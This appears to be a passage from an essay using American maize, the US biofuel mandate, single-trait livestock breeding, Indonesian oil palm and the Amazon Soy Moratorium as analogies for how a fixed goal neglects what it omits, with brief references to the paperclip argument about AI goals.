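| This farm adopts the new seed | $1,700 | −$209 |

Each farm is better off adopting, whatever the others do. But when all of them adopt, each goes from a profit of $1,000 to a loss of $209, and the gain goes to grain buyers. A single owner of all the farms would take the fall in price into account and grow less, but competing farmers have no such reason to hold back, so they do so only after the price has fallen.

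American maize fits this account well. Hybrid seed, which comes from crossing inbred lines, made up 0.1 percent of the crop in 1933, half of it within ten years and over 90 percent by 1956, according to Ag Proud's *Historic agricultural data now online*. Yields rose from 43 bushels an acre in 1948 to 186.5 in 2025. The price of maize roughly tripled over those years, while consumer prices rose about thirteenfold. Although yields more than quadrupled, revenue per acre was about the same after inflation, at $55 in 1948 and $765 in 2025.

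### New buyers and public money

If price is what limits maize, anything that raises demand or adds to farmers' income should let it expand. Both have happened on a large scale.

Bond and colleagues expected 6.2 billion bushels of the 2025 crop to go mainly to animal feed, 5.6 billion to fuel ethanol, and 1.4 billion to seed, food and other industrial products, including high-fructose corn syrup. At 2025 yields, the corn for ethanol required about 30 million acres. Roughly a third of each kernel becomes animal feed after distilling, so the net area used for ethanol is nearer 20 million acres, or more than a fifth of the harvested area.

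Producers work to create such demand. When USDA raised its estimate of the 2025 crop above 17 billion bushels, the maize growers' association asked Congress and the president for new export markets and wider access to ethanol. The ethanol industry's association asked for permission to sell petrol with 15 percent ethanol all year round. The industry estimates that year-round sales would use more than 2 billion extra bushels of maize and sorghum, according to Farm Policy News' *USDA Says 2025 Corn Production Hit 17 Billion Bushels*. If all of it were maize, growing it would take about 11 million acres at 2025 yields. An industry that reaches a limit on its growth can therefore try to get that limit loosened, and this one has political allies.

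Government payments have some of the same effect. At the end of 2025, USDA announced $11 billion in "bridge" payments to growers of maize, soya and similar crops. Illinois Extension's *Farm economic outlook central Illinois 2026* (2026) projected about $13.5 billion more from two standing programmes, which pay out when prices or revenues fall below set levels. *USDA Announces Commodity Payment Rates for Farmer Bridge Assistance Program* (Allen, 2026) lists a bridge payment of $44.36 an acre for maize, compared with $42.91 under an earlier emergency programme. At the 2025 yield, the bridge payment comes to about 24 cents a bushel.

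It is less clear how far this aid expands planting. The standing programmes pay according to a farm's past acreage, so planting another acre does not directly bring in more aid. The government announced the bridge payments after the 2025 harvest, too late to affect what farmers planted that year. But after repeated rescues, farmers may come to expect the next one, and the money keeps farms in business that might otherwise have given up land. Paulson and colleagues projected that an acre of Illinois land split between maize and soya would earn $11 in 2026 with $25 of expected aid, and lose $14 without it. Even with aid, the same land lost money on average from 2023 to 2025.

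### The fuel mandate and its effect on land

The Renewable Fuel Standard is a better test of what happens when demand rises. Congress passed this law in 2005 and greatly expanded it in 2007. It requires transport fuel to include growing volumes of biofuel, most of which has been maize ethanol. In *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) estimated how the 2007 expansion affected prices and land.

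They compared the expanded mandate with a scenario in which ethanol production met only the 2005 requirement. The difference was 5.5 billion gallons a year, which takes about 1.3 billion bushels of maize after subtracting the feed that distilleries return. They then projected what prices would have been for the crops of 2006 to 2010 without the expansion, and compared these with actual prices. For the projection they used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts several quantities from their own and one another's past values.

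They then estimated how farmers respond to prices. One part of the analysis covered which crops farmers plant on existing fields. Another covered the probability that land would move between crops, pasture and the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to keep land under grass or other permanent plants. They applied the price increases to these models to estimate the change in land use between 2008 and 2016.

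| | Estimated effect of the 2007 expansion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maize price | +31% | 5% to 70% |
| Soya price | +19% | −8% to 72% |
| Wheat price | +20% | 2% to 60% |
| Maize area | +2.8 million hectares (8.7%) | 2.4 to 3.1 million hectares |
| Total cropland | +2.1 million hectares (2.4%) | 1.8 to 2.5 million hectares |

Farmers created most of the added cropland, 1.8 million hectares, by ploughing up pasture, conservation land and other natural or semi-natural cover. The rest was land they would otherwise have retired. The intervals for area look too narrow, apparently because they take the central price estimate as given. The maize price may have risen by only 5 percent, in which case the extra maize area could be far smaller than 2.4 million hectares.

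In *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”*, Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues object that the mandate did not cause all 5.5 billion gallons of extra ethanol. Oil prices rose, tax credits favoured ethanol, and refiners needed to replace MTBE, a petrol additive that bans had removed from the market. Planting data give this objection some support. Maize planting rose by 19 percent in the spring of 2007, before the expanded mandate became law that December, though farmers and traders may have anticipated the law.

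Lark and colleagues partly accept the point. They wrote in the original paper that their findings represent the effects of maize ethanol in general, whatever caused its growth. In a second response, which the ethanol trade group Growth Energy hosts as *DOE Scientists Release Comments Citing Inaccuracies and Misrepresentations from Lark Study* (2022), the critics argue that the paper's title should then not have named the mandate. That seems fair, but extra demand for ethanol would weaken the price check on expansion whether it came from a law or from expensive oil.

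The critics also question the price estimate. It comes from years when crop prices were rising steeply, but Lark and colleagues apply it to a period in which prices later fell. This is a serious problem because the land estimates depend on the price estimate. Prices can fall and still be higher than they would have been without ethanol, but a comparison for 2006 to 2010 cannot show that this was true in 2016.

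A further objection is that higher yields offset ethanol's demand for land. Taheripour and colleagues calculate that higher yields between 2008 and 2016 freed 9.6 million acres of maize land, while the extra ethanol needed 10.9 million acres, less 5.5 million for the animal feed it returned. The country therefore needed 4.3 million fewer acres than in 2008, so they doubt that ethanol caused much expansion. But ethanol's effect should be measured against 2016 without the extra ethanol, not against 2008. By their own figures, ethanol kept about 5.3 million acres in use that higher yields would otherwise have freed. That is close to Lark and colleagues' estimate of 5.2 million acres of added cropland, though partly by luck, because the critics' calculation ignores changes in price and uses the same disputed 5.5 billion gallons.

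The two sides also disagree about which land farmers ploughed. Taheripour and colleagues examined aerial and satellite images of places in two counties and found that supposedly new cropland had often lain idle for less than ten years. Lark replied for the group in *Lark Response to Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US RFS” Study* that the new cropland had specifically been pasture and conservation land, and that the criticisms rest on misunderstandings. A field's history matters a great deal for the carbon in its soil but less for the question of what limits farming, and the critics themselves describe these fields as marginal land that goes in and out of crops as prices change.

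USDA's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022) is mostly about carbon. Lark and colleagues concluded that maize ethanol is probably at least 24 percent more carbon-intensive than petrol. USDA replies that their figures imply a loss of 72.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre of converted land. By USDA's own model, conservation grassland stores about 0.4 tonnes a year, or 6 tonnes over a 15-year contract. Even if USDA is right, Lark and colleagues' estimate of how much land farmers converted could still be correct.

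On land, USDA objects that the government sets enrolment in the conservation programme independently of the fuel mandate. Taheripour and colleagues add that Congress had cut the programme's funding, so land would have left it anyway. This could account for part of the increase in cropland, but it does not explain why owners planted crops on the released land instead of grazing it, a choice that depends partly on crop prices.

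Even by Lark and colleagues' estimates, price increases of 20 to 30 percent for the three crops expanded cropland by only 2.4 percent. Maize area grew more than that, mainly because farmers planted it more often on fields they already worked. The mandate also requires set volumes of fuel, so the demand it guarantees is limited. Lark and colleagues estimate that each additional billion gallons a year would expand American cropland by about 0.4 percent.

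## Chickens and dairy cows bred for one trait

More American maize goes to animal feed than to any other use, and breeders have changed the animals that eat it as much as they have changed the crop. They score animals on one or more traits and breed from the highest scorers, so the score works as a written target. It does not protect the traits it omits. Decades of records on chickens and cattle show what happened to those traits. These records matter for the paperclip argument because the machine's goal omits nearly everything.

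### How selecting one trait changes others

Selection works if animals differ in a trait and pass on some of the difference. Heritability, written *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on. If the chosen parents exceed the average by *S*, their offspring exceed it by about *h*² × *S*. Progress is faster in species that have many young and breed early. A hen can have 120 chicks a year and a cockerel close to 1,000, according to the University of Alberta, while a cow may have only one calf.

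Selecting for one trait also changes other traits if some of the same genes affect them. Geneticists measure this link with a genetic correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. When selection raises one trait by one genetic standard deviation (the typical spread of inherited merit among the animals), a second trait changes by *r* times its own genetic standard deviation.

In dairy cows, the pregnancy rate is the share of cows available for breeding that conceive in each 21-day cycle. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a genetic correlation of −0.18 between this rate and milk protein yield. If breeders raise protein yield by five standard deviations, the pregnancy rate falls by about 0.9 standard deviations. Even a weak correlation does substantial damage if selection continues in the same direction for long enough. The damage is slow to repair because the heritability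 of the pregnancy rate is only about 0.04. Parents 10 percentage points above average would raise the next generation's rate by 0.4 points.

One explanation for negative correlations is that an animal has limited energy and nutrients, so the more it uses for growth or milk, the less it has for everything else. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* argues that traits outside the breeding goal are the most likely to suffer. It cites a meta-analysis in which selecting poultry for faster growth substantially weakened their immune function.

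### Broilers since 1957

Poultry scientists at the University of Alberta measured how far selection has changed broilers, the chickens raised for meat. They raised 180 chicks from each of three strains for eight weeks on the same modern feed. Two strains came from the commercial birds of 1957 and 1978, and researchers had maintained them since without further selection. The third was the Ross 308, a commercial bird of 2005.

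| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Feed per gram of weight gained (to 42 days) | Feed per gram of breast meat (22 to 56 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.88 g | 28.2 g |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 1.90 g | 17.0 g |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.67 g | 9.4 g |

The 2005 birds weighed 4.6 times as much as the 1957 birds. All the birds had the same feed and housing, so the difference must be mostly genetic, although the feed was designed for the modern strain and may have suited the older ones less well. The 2005 birds also used 42 percent less feed per gram of growth, partly because the 1957 birds wasted a good deal of theirs.

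The rest of the broiler's body did not keep up with its breast. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* reports that the main breast muscle makes up nearly 18 percent of a modern broiler's weight at five weeks, compared with about 9 percent in a line unselected since the 1950s. *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) links the heavier breast and weaker legs to poor walking and frequent lameness. The heart and lungs also have to supply more muscle with oxygen. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* describes how the mismatch between oxygen demand and supply predisposes birds to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen that accompanies heart failure. Within the breast, muscle fibres can thicken without small blood vessels growing to match. But *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health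 and Welfare on Meat Quality* warns against concluding that fast growth inevitably causes the circulation to fail.

Farmers bear only part of these costs because they slaughter broilers at five to seven weeks. In one study that Bennett and colleagues cite, keeping the birds until nine weeks instead of five raised the death rate sevenfold.

The parents of broilers carry the same genes for growth, but they have to live long enough to breed. Excess fat reduces their fertility, so farmers keep breeding hens hungry. *Fighting Fat With Fat* describes this restricted feeding as the default remedy. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* reports that increasingly severe feed restriction and selection for lean growth have together roughly halved the birds' body fat in 30 years. Lower fertility does cost the owner money, since an infertile hen produces no chicks,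 but the industry responded by rationing feed and kept selecting for growth.

### How much faster a chicken could grow

Selection for growth may be close to a biological limit. A modern broiler reaches 2.2 kilograms in 34 to 35 days. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a bird growing as fast as its biology appears to allow would reach that weight only 1.2 days sooner, on 8 percent less feed energy. Bennett and colleagues also find that growth rates have been levelling off since about 2000, though their trend is based on only nine sets of birds, from different breeds and countries.

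This limit applies to how much a bird grows per day or per gram of feed, not to how many birds farmers raise. Even with no further gains in efficiency, the broiler industry could keep expanding as long as people bought more chicken.

### Milk, fertility and a wider index

In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture began ranking dairy cattle on an economic index that counted only milk and butterfat. It added protein a few years later. Holsteins, the main American breed, gave 79 percent more milk a year in 2004 than in 1964, but they took about 30 days longer to conceive.

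*Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that connects rising milk yield with falling fertility. Since 1964 the University of Minnesota has maintained one group of Holsteins without selection while breeding another for high milk yield. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected cows, but in the selected cows yield rose and fertility fell, both at a nearly constant rate. The university managed both groups the same way, so feed and housing can't explain the difference.

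A comparison of the two groups' genomes suggests how this happened. Selection had changed about 40 percent of the genome in 40 years. Some harmful gene variants may have spread by "hitchhiking", which means they were inherited along with a favoured variant close by on the same chromosome. Ma and colleagues found 198 genes with known fertility functions in or near the regions that selection had changed. In those regions, variants that raised milk yield were more likely to lower the pregnancy rate than they were across the whole genome. This is suggestive, but the comparison of the herds is much stronger evidence that selection caused the decline.

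The department widened its index in steps. *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* (VanRaden, 2004) gives the early weights, and USDA (2025) gives the later ones. The table groups these weights, using their absolute values.

| Share of the index (%) | 1971 | 1994 | 2003 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, fat and protein | 100 | 74 | 55 | 35 | 39 |
| Lifespan and survival | 0 | 20 | 11 | 22 | 19 |
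| Fertility | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Udder health and disease | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Calving ease, udder and leg shape | 0 | 0 | 15 | 16 | 5 |
| Body size and feed use | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 25 |

The index's weights come from estimates of farm profit. In 2003, each extra day that a cow took to conceive cost about $1.47. Of that, 10 cents went on detecting when she was in heat, 12 cents on pregnancy checks and 50 cents on semen and insemination. The other 75 cents was profit lost because she gave milk for longer or shorter than the ideal period. Each additional percentage point of pregnancy rate saves about four days, and VanRaden counted 2.8 milking periods in a cow's life. A point was worth 1.47 × 4 × 2.8, or about $16.50, which was rounded to $17 in the index.

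Owners changed the target after its side effects had begun to cost them money. They could do so because they controlled the index, but people might not be able to change a capable AI's goal. Fertility had been falling for about four decades before the index gave it any weight. A side effect has to be measurable as well as costly before anyone can add it to an index, and fertility had no national genetic evaluation until 2003. The delay was also partly a choice, since Sweden's national index already included 12 traits in 1975.

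Fertility has since improved. *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle* reports that inherited merit for pregnancy rate rose over 15 years, partly because the index included it and partly because DNA testing made selection more accurate. Actual pregnancy rates rose even more, according to *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds*, which attributes much of the increase to better management, including timed insemination. The rise began around 2000, so the addition of fertility to the index in 2003 can't explain its start.

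The wider index still targets profit, so fertility counts only as much as it adds to profit. In 2025 a point of pregnancy rate was worth $6 in the main index and $17.30 in the version for grazing herds, which need their cows to calve in the same season. USDA expects selection on the main index to raise two other measures of fertility by about 2 percentage points per decade, while the pregnancy rate falls by 0.2 points.

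### Fewer cows, more chickens

Higher yields per animal had opposite results in the chicken and dairy industries. *The environmental impact of dairy production* (Capper, Cady and Bauman, 2009) modelled the resources American dairy farming used in 1944 and 2007.

| | 1944 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk per cow (kg a year) | 2,074 | 9,193 | +343% |
| Total milk (billion kg) | 53.0 | 84.2 | +59% |
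| Cows (million) | 25.6 | 9.2 | −64% |
| Animals per million kg of milk | 948 | 202 | −79% |
| Feed per kg of milk | 8.3 kg | 1.9 kg | −77% |
| Land per kg of milk | 17.1 m² | 1.6 m² | −90% |

The animal count includes bulls and young stock. Multiplying the last two rows by total milk shows that the whole industry used about 64 percent less feed and 85 percent less land in 2007 than in 1944, even though it produced more milk.

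Much of the saving in feed comes from spreading the energy a cow needs to stay alive over more milk. By Capper and colleagues' figures, a cow giving 7 kilograms of milk a day needs 2.2 megacalories per kilogram, and one giving 29 kilograms needs 1.1. These figures imply that a cow needs about 10 megacalories a day regardless of yield, plus 0.75 for each kilogram of milk. As yields rise, the fixed amount becomes a smaller share of the total, so further increases save less. Doubling the yield from 29 to 58 kilograms would cut the energy needed per kilogram by only about 16 percent.

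The land figure overstates what breeding achieved, because maize yields more than quadrupled over the same period and farmers moved cows off pasture, much of which was unsuitable for crops. The results also come from a model, and one of its three authors worked for Elanco, an animal-health company. The fall in cow numbers is more reliable because it comes from national statistics. Yield per cow has kept rising, to about 11,000 kilograms in 2024, according to *Influence of herd and environmental factors and phenotypic trends*.

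The herd shrank because demand for milk grew much more slowly than milk per cow. Total milk output rose by 59 percent while the American population more than doubled, so output per person fell. By contrast, the average American ate 9.4 kilograms of chicken in 1950 and 39.2 kilograms in 2005. If feed per kilogram of chicken fell by 42 percent, as in the Alberta trial, producing the chicken one person ate still took about 2.4 times as much feed in 2005 as in 1950.

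Cheaper production was probably one cause of this growth. American poultry prices rose only half as fast as overall consumer prices between 1960 and 2004, so poultry became relatively cheaper, as a rebound effect would require. But the product also changed. Processors sold 83 percent of broilers as whole birds in 1962 and only 11 percent in 2005, when most reached shoppers as cuts or prepared food. So the growth in demand can't all be a rebound from better breeding.

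Bennett and colleagues estimate that 22.7 billion chickens are alive worldwide at any one time and that people ate 65.8 billion in 2016. Poultry, most of it chicken, had about three times the biomass of all wild birds combined. The two chicken counts are hard to reconcile. If broilers live for six weeks, slaughtering 65.8 billion a year requires only about 7.6 billion alive at once, and laying hens and slower-growing birds would have to make up the other 15 billion. Bennett and colleagues suspect that the slaughter figure is too low. *Utilizing Flaxseed as an Antimicrobial Alternative in Chickens* gives more recent and higher figures of about 27 billion poultry alive and more than 70 billion slaughtered a year.

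Faster growth would have reduced the number of broilers alive at any one time if demand had stayed the same. Birds took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now take five or six, so half as many need to be alive to supply the same number for slaughter.

### Selecting cages instead of hens

Breeders who select the hens that lay the most eggs may not get more eggs overall. Hens in a shared cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and a hen may lay more because she takes food and space from the others.

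Suppose a gene makes a hen lay 10 more eggs but makes each of her cage-mates lay 2 fewer. In a cage of 12 hens, the total falls by 12 eggs (10 − 11 × 2 = −12). A breeder will favour the gene when ranking individual hens but reject it when ranking whole cages.

*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes how the geneticist William Muir tested selection by cage. He housed each family of hens together in cages of nine and kept or rejected the whole family on its joint record. Deaths fell from 68 percent of hens in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports that eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year. Much of the gain came from more hens surviving to lay.

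In a later experiment, Muir compared these hens with commercial birds from the same original stock. The company had spent 20 more years selecting the commercial line for egg output in single cages. When the hens lived alone, the commercial line laid more eggs. In cages of 12, Muir's line laid more, and 89 percent of the commercial hens had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 20 percent of Muir's line and 54 percent of an unselected line. Both breeding programmes had the same aim, but the commercial one measured output in conditions where hens could not harm each other.

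These death rates are higher than a commercial farm would see, because Muir left the hens' beaks intact and the lights bright to let pecking go unchecked, whereas egg producers trim beaks and dim the lights to control it. The effect isn't limited to hens. Muir and colleagues also selected quail for body weight in cages of 16. Selection raised body weight about ten times as much when the birds shared a cage with relatives as when they shared it with random birds, because a quail that harmed related cage-mates held back its own family.

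### Suffering as an unpriced cost

Muir's hens suffered less because dead hens lay no eggs, so the owner's interest and theirs coincided. Where the two differ, the dairy index reflects the owner's. USDA acknowledges that society may value animal welfare but gives it no monetary value in the index, and this is still true of the revision in use in 2026. The index counts a painful udder infection because it spoils milk and costs money to treat, but leaves out pain that doesn't affect profit.

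Broilers bred for higher welfare would cost more to raise. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* models a higher-welfare bird that takes 56 days to reach 2.2 kilograms, and finds it needs 27 percent more feed energy. Because each bird lives longer, farmers would also need about 60 percent more birds alive at once to supply the same amount of meat. They have little reason to accept these costs unless buyers pay for them or a law requires all farmers to accept them.

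Some buyers do pay for slow-growing chickens. Slow-growing yellow-feathered birds made up 22 percent of China's broilers in 2024, according to *Effects of Different Rearing Systems (Cage vs. Free-Range) on Growth Performance*. Customers prefer them for their flavour, so any benefit to the birds is incidental and would disappear if breeders produced a fast-growing chicken that tasted as good.

Laws have dealt more directly with housing. In 2012 the European Union banned conventional battery cages, so egg producers there must use cage-free systems or larger "furnished" cages with perches and nests. When Muir and colleagues wrote in 2014, battery cages were still the most common housing in the United States and gave each hen 412 to 438 square centimetres, about two-thirds of a sheet of A4 paper. Cage-free hens can forage, nest and bathe in dust, but they live in larger flocks, where pecking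 and broken bones are more common. A cage ban therefore makes aggressive hens more costly and gives egg producers a financial reason to want the calmer birds that Muir had shown how to breed.

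## Oil palm and soy at the edge of the forest

World farmland has grown slowly since 1960, but some crops have spread quickly into wild land. Indonesia had about 1 million hectares of oil palm in 1990 and now has more than 16 million. Brazil grew soy on about 11 million hectares in 1990 and on about 47 million in 2024–25. If any branch of modern farming comes close to expanding without limit, it should be oil palm or soy.

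*Slowing deforestation in Indonesia follows declining oil palm expansion* (Gaveau, Locatelli and colleagues, 2022) uses satellite images to map Indonesia's oil palm plantations for each year from 2001 to 2019. The mapped area doubled from 7.8 to 16.2 million hectares, about 9 percent of the country's land. A check against sharper images showed that the map missed about a third of the area smallholders had planted, so the true total was nearer 18.8 million hectares. Over the same years Indonesia lost 9.8 million hectares of old-growth forest, 11 percent of what it had in 2000. By 2019, oil palm covered 3.1 million of those hectares.

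Nearly two-thirds of the new plantations went onto land that had no old-growth forest left in 2000. That figure may understate the harm from oil palm, because much of the open land was cleared in the 1980s and 1990s, when Indonesia lost forest three times as fast. *Land in limbo* finds that nearly a third of the old-growth forest cleared in Indonesia became idle land, and that oil palm later spread onto some of it. How much forest loss to blame on oil palm therefore depends on how long a gap one allows between clearing and planting.

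Most Brazilian soy grows outside the Amazon rainforest, but the crop has also spread fast within it. The Amazon's soy harvest rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the Bren School at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The area under soy grew 344 percent between 2009 and 2022, according to Gonçalves (2026), *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode acelerar desmatamento na Amazônia*. By 2024 soy covered roughly 9 million hectares, about 2 percent of the region, judging by figures in Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*. Until 2006, nearly a third of the expansion directly replaced forest.

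### Why demand was no early limit

When American maize growers all produce more, they lower their own price. A region with a small share of a world market lowers the price much less. The Amazon, for example, supplied roughly 5 percent of the world's soy in 2019. Suppose it doubled its harvest from that share, and each 1 percent fall in price led buyers to take 0.3 percent more and growers elsewhere to produce 0.5 percent less. The price would then fall by only about 6 percent, and the region's revenue would rise by 87 percent. Most of the adjustment would fall on other growers and on buyers, so the lower price would give the region little reason to stop expanding.

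Indonesia makes half of the world's palm oil, too much for this explanation to work for long. If it doubled its output while other countries kept theirs the same, world supply would rise by 50 percent, and even with an elasticity of demand of 1, the price would fall by a third. Demand did not limit expansion in the 2000s because it grew faster than supply. The Chinese and Indian economies were booming, and the price of crude palm oil rose from $261 a tonne in 2000 to $1,077 in 2011 while companies planted at record rates. Those economies slowed around 2011–12, just as the new plantations were adding to supply. The market could not readily absorb the extra oil, and by 2019 the price had halved.

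### Palm oil: price, permits and pledges

New oil palm planting in Indonesia peaked at 840,000 hectares in 2009 and again at 800,000 in 2012, then fell to 160,000 in 2019. The area of forest that growers cleared and planted within the same year fell from 310,000 hectares in 2012 to 59,000 in 2019. Forest still covered 46 percent of Indonesia's land, but Sumatra had only 6 million hectares of lowland forest left, and much of what remained across the country was protected or hard to reach.

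Gaveau and colleagues found that a 1 percent fall in the palm oil price was associated with a 1.08 percent fall in new company plantations and a 0.68 percent fall in forest loss. At that rate, the price drop between 2011 and 2019 would have reduced new planting by about 54 percent. Planting fell by 80 percent from its 2012 level, though part of that may reflect young smallholdings that the satellites missed. So price could explain about half of the decline on a logarithmic scale. This may overstate the effect of price, because other restraints on planting began just as the price started to fall, and a correlation over 19 years can't easily separate them.

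One of these restraints was a moratorium on new permits for oil palm on peatland and in "primary" forest, which the Indonesian government introduced in 2011 and made permanent in 2019. The ban did not cover existing permits or old-growth forest that loggers had already selectively cut, which the government classes as "secondary". Enforcement of land rules was also weak. In 2019 about 3.1 million hectares of oil palm, 19 percent of the total, stood in the State Forest Zone, where the law prohibits it.

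Many of the largest palm oil traders and producers pledged to stop buying or producing oil from newly cleared land. Outsiders can now use satellite images to watch for violations in nearly real time, but critics worry that buyers still break their pledges because supply chains are not fully transparent.

Smallholders' planting fell along with the companies'. Permits and pledges apply mainly to companies, so the parallel decline suggests a shared cause. Gaveau and colleagues found no statistically significant link between smallholder planting and price, the obvious candidate.

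Palm oil prices recovered after 2019, which makes it easier to separate the effect of price from that of the other restraints. Wageningen University & Research's *Indonesian deforestation and palm oil plantation expansion slows down* reports that companies converted 15,540 hectares of primary forest to oil palm in 2021, compared with 224,100 in 2012, although palm oil cost about $1,000 a tonne in both years. If price had been the only restraint, clearing should have recovered along with it.

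That comparison is slightly unfair, because planting seems to lag price. The price peaked in 2008 and 2011, and planting peaked a year after each. The 2020 price of $666 may be a better guide to planting in 2021. Applying the 1.08 figure to the difference between the 2011 and 2020 prices gives an expected 133,000 hectares of conversion in 2021, still more than eight times the actual area. Something besides the current price kept companies from planting more. Wageningen University & Research points to high production costs, uncertain markets and regulation. The government cancelled the permits of 137 palm oil companies in January 2022, too late to affect the 2021 figure.

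Low prices probably caused much of the early fall in planting, and rules, pledges and costs then kept planting low when prices recovered. How much each of those three contributed is unknown.

### How traders closed the market to soy from cleared forest

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to clearing in the Amazon. By July, two trade associations whose members bought 90 percent of the region's soy had agreed to the Amazon Soy Moratorium, a commitment not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land there. The traders first agreed to it for two years, kept renewing it, and in 2016 extended it indefinitely. They also moved the cut-off date from July 2006 to July 2008, so only soy from land cleared after that date stayed barred.

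The moratorium was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20 percent of their property. It was voluntary, but the traders could detect violations. Each year a working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies commissioned maps of soy fields. In municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy, it compared new fields with the government's satellite record of deforestation. Rausch reports in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that this monitoring covered 98 percent of the soy area in 2018/19 and checked clearings larger than 25 hectares. The group then identified the farms through a public property register and field visits, and traders checked its list before buying.

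The moratorium weakened the profit motive for clearing forest, even on farms that grew no soy. Farmers could still clear land for cattle, but ranchers and speculators often expect to sell cleared land to soy growers later, and land was worth less if the main traders would never buy soy grown on it.

Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, estimated how much forest the moratorium saved. A before-and-after comparison would have included the effects of falling crop prices and stricter government enforcement, so they compared the Amazon with part of the neighbouring Cerrado, a savanna region where the moratorium did not apply. They used the part inside the "Legal Amazon", an administrative area where many of the same government policies apply.

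| Forest on land suitable for soy | Cleared per year before the moratorium | Cleared per year, 2006–2016 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3.2% | 1.1% | −2.1 |
| Cerrado within the Legal Amazon | 2.7% | about 1.3% | −1.4 |

Clearing on soy-suitable land fell by about 0.7 points more in the Amazon than in the Cerrado. Some of that gap could have come from policies that targeted the Amazon as a whole, so Heilmayr and colleagues made the same comparison for land unsuitable for soy, where the moratorium should have had little effect. They then subtracted the second gap from the first. This "triple difference" compares clearing before and after the moratorium, in the Amazon and the Cerrado, and on suitable and unsuitable land. With further controls, they estimate that the moratorium reduced clearing on soy-suitable land by 0.66 points a year, with a margin of error of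 0.32.

This amounts to 1.8 million hectares of forest saved between 2006 and 2016, plus or minus 0.9 million, or 35 percent less clearing than there would otherwise have been. It accounts for only a quarter of the total decline in clearing on soy-suitable land in the Amazon. Clearing was already falling before 2006, as the government created reserves and increased penalties. The government later restricted credit to farmers who broke forest rules.

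The effect also depended on enforcement. On soy-suitable land in the states of Mato Grosso and Pará, clearing fell by 1.53 percentage points where the working group monitored soy and the owner had registered the property. Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant change where neither was true, and no measurable effect from registration alone. A general decline in the incentive to clear land would not have produced this pattern, though farmers who registered may have differed from those who didn't.

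Opponents of the moratorium dispute that it worked. Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) describes a study, filed in a court case over the moratorium, in which a Brazilian competition institute argues that the moratorium had no proven environmental effect. The margins of error are wide enough to dispute the size of the effect, but the difference between monitored and unmonitored places makes it harder to argue that there was no effect.

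### Did clearing move to the Cerrado?

A rule that protects one region may push the same activity into another. If soy growers had responded to the moratorium by clearing the Cerrado, that clearing would have offset some of the forest saved in the Amazon. It would also have made the estimate of the savings too high, because each hectare of clearing that moved would count roughly twice, once as forest saved in the Amazon and once as extra clearing in the region used for comparison.

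Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015) cites an estimate that about 20 percent of new soy fields in the Cerrado replaced savanna. But growers might have cleared that land even without the moratorium. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign of displacement near the border with the Amazon. After the moratorium, forest loss on soy-suitable land close to the Amazon did not rise relative to loss on similar land farther away. This test would miss an increase spread evenly over the whole Cerrado, and they acknowledge they can't rule out more distant effects. Rausch and colleagues, who favour the moratorium, also accept that there is evidence of some pressure moving to other regions.

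Displacement could also happen through cattle, if soy takes over old pasture and ranchers clear forest to replace it. Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant increase in clearing for uses other than soy, possibly because the moratorium lowered the resale value of newly cleared pasture and other policies discouraged clearing at the same time.

Soy growers had little need to go elsewhere because the Amazon had between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of land cleared before the 2008 cut-off, and soy could spread over it freely. Direct conversion of forest to soy fell to nearly zero while the soy area more than tripled. The moratorium restrained the clearing of forest for soy, but it did not limit how much soy the region grew. Such a rule is easy to obey while cleared land is plentiful. Once that land ran out, growers would have to accept a limit on their output or try to change the rule.

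### What happened when the moratorium ended

Growers set out to change the Amazon Soy Moratorium long before the cleared land ran out. In 2024 Mato Grosso, Brazil's leading soy state, passed a law that withdraws tax incentives from companies whose environmental commitments go beyond legal requirements. Other soy states passed similar laws. A judge first suspended the Mato Grosso law, then in April 2025 allowed its main provision to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to a vote in Brazil's Supreme Court (STF, *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*, 2025).

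The competition authority, Cade, was meanwhile investigating whether the traders had acted as a cartel. Its staff had ordered a preventive measure against the agreement, and Cade's *Ata de Sessão de Julgamento* (2025) records that the tribunal postponed the measure's start to 1 January 2026 as well. The coordination under investigation also made the moratorium effective, because if only some traders refuse soy from cleared land, farmers can sell it to the others.

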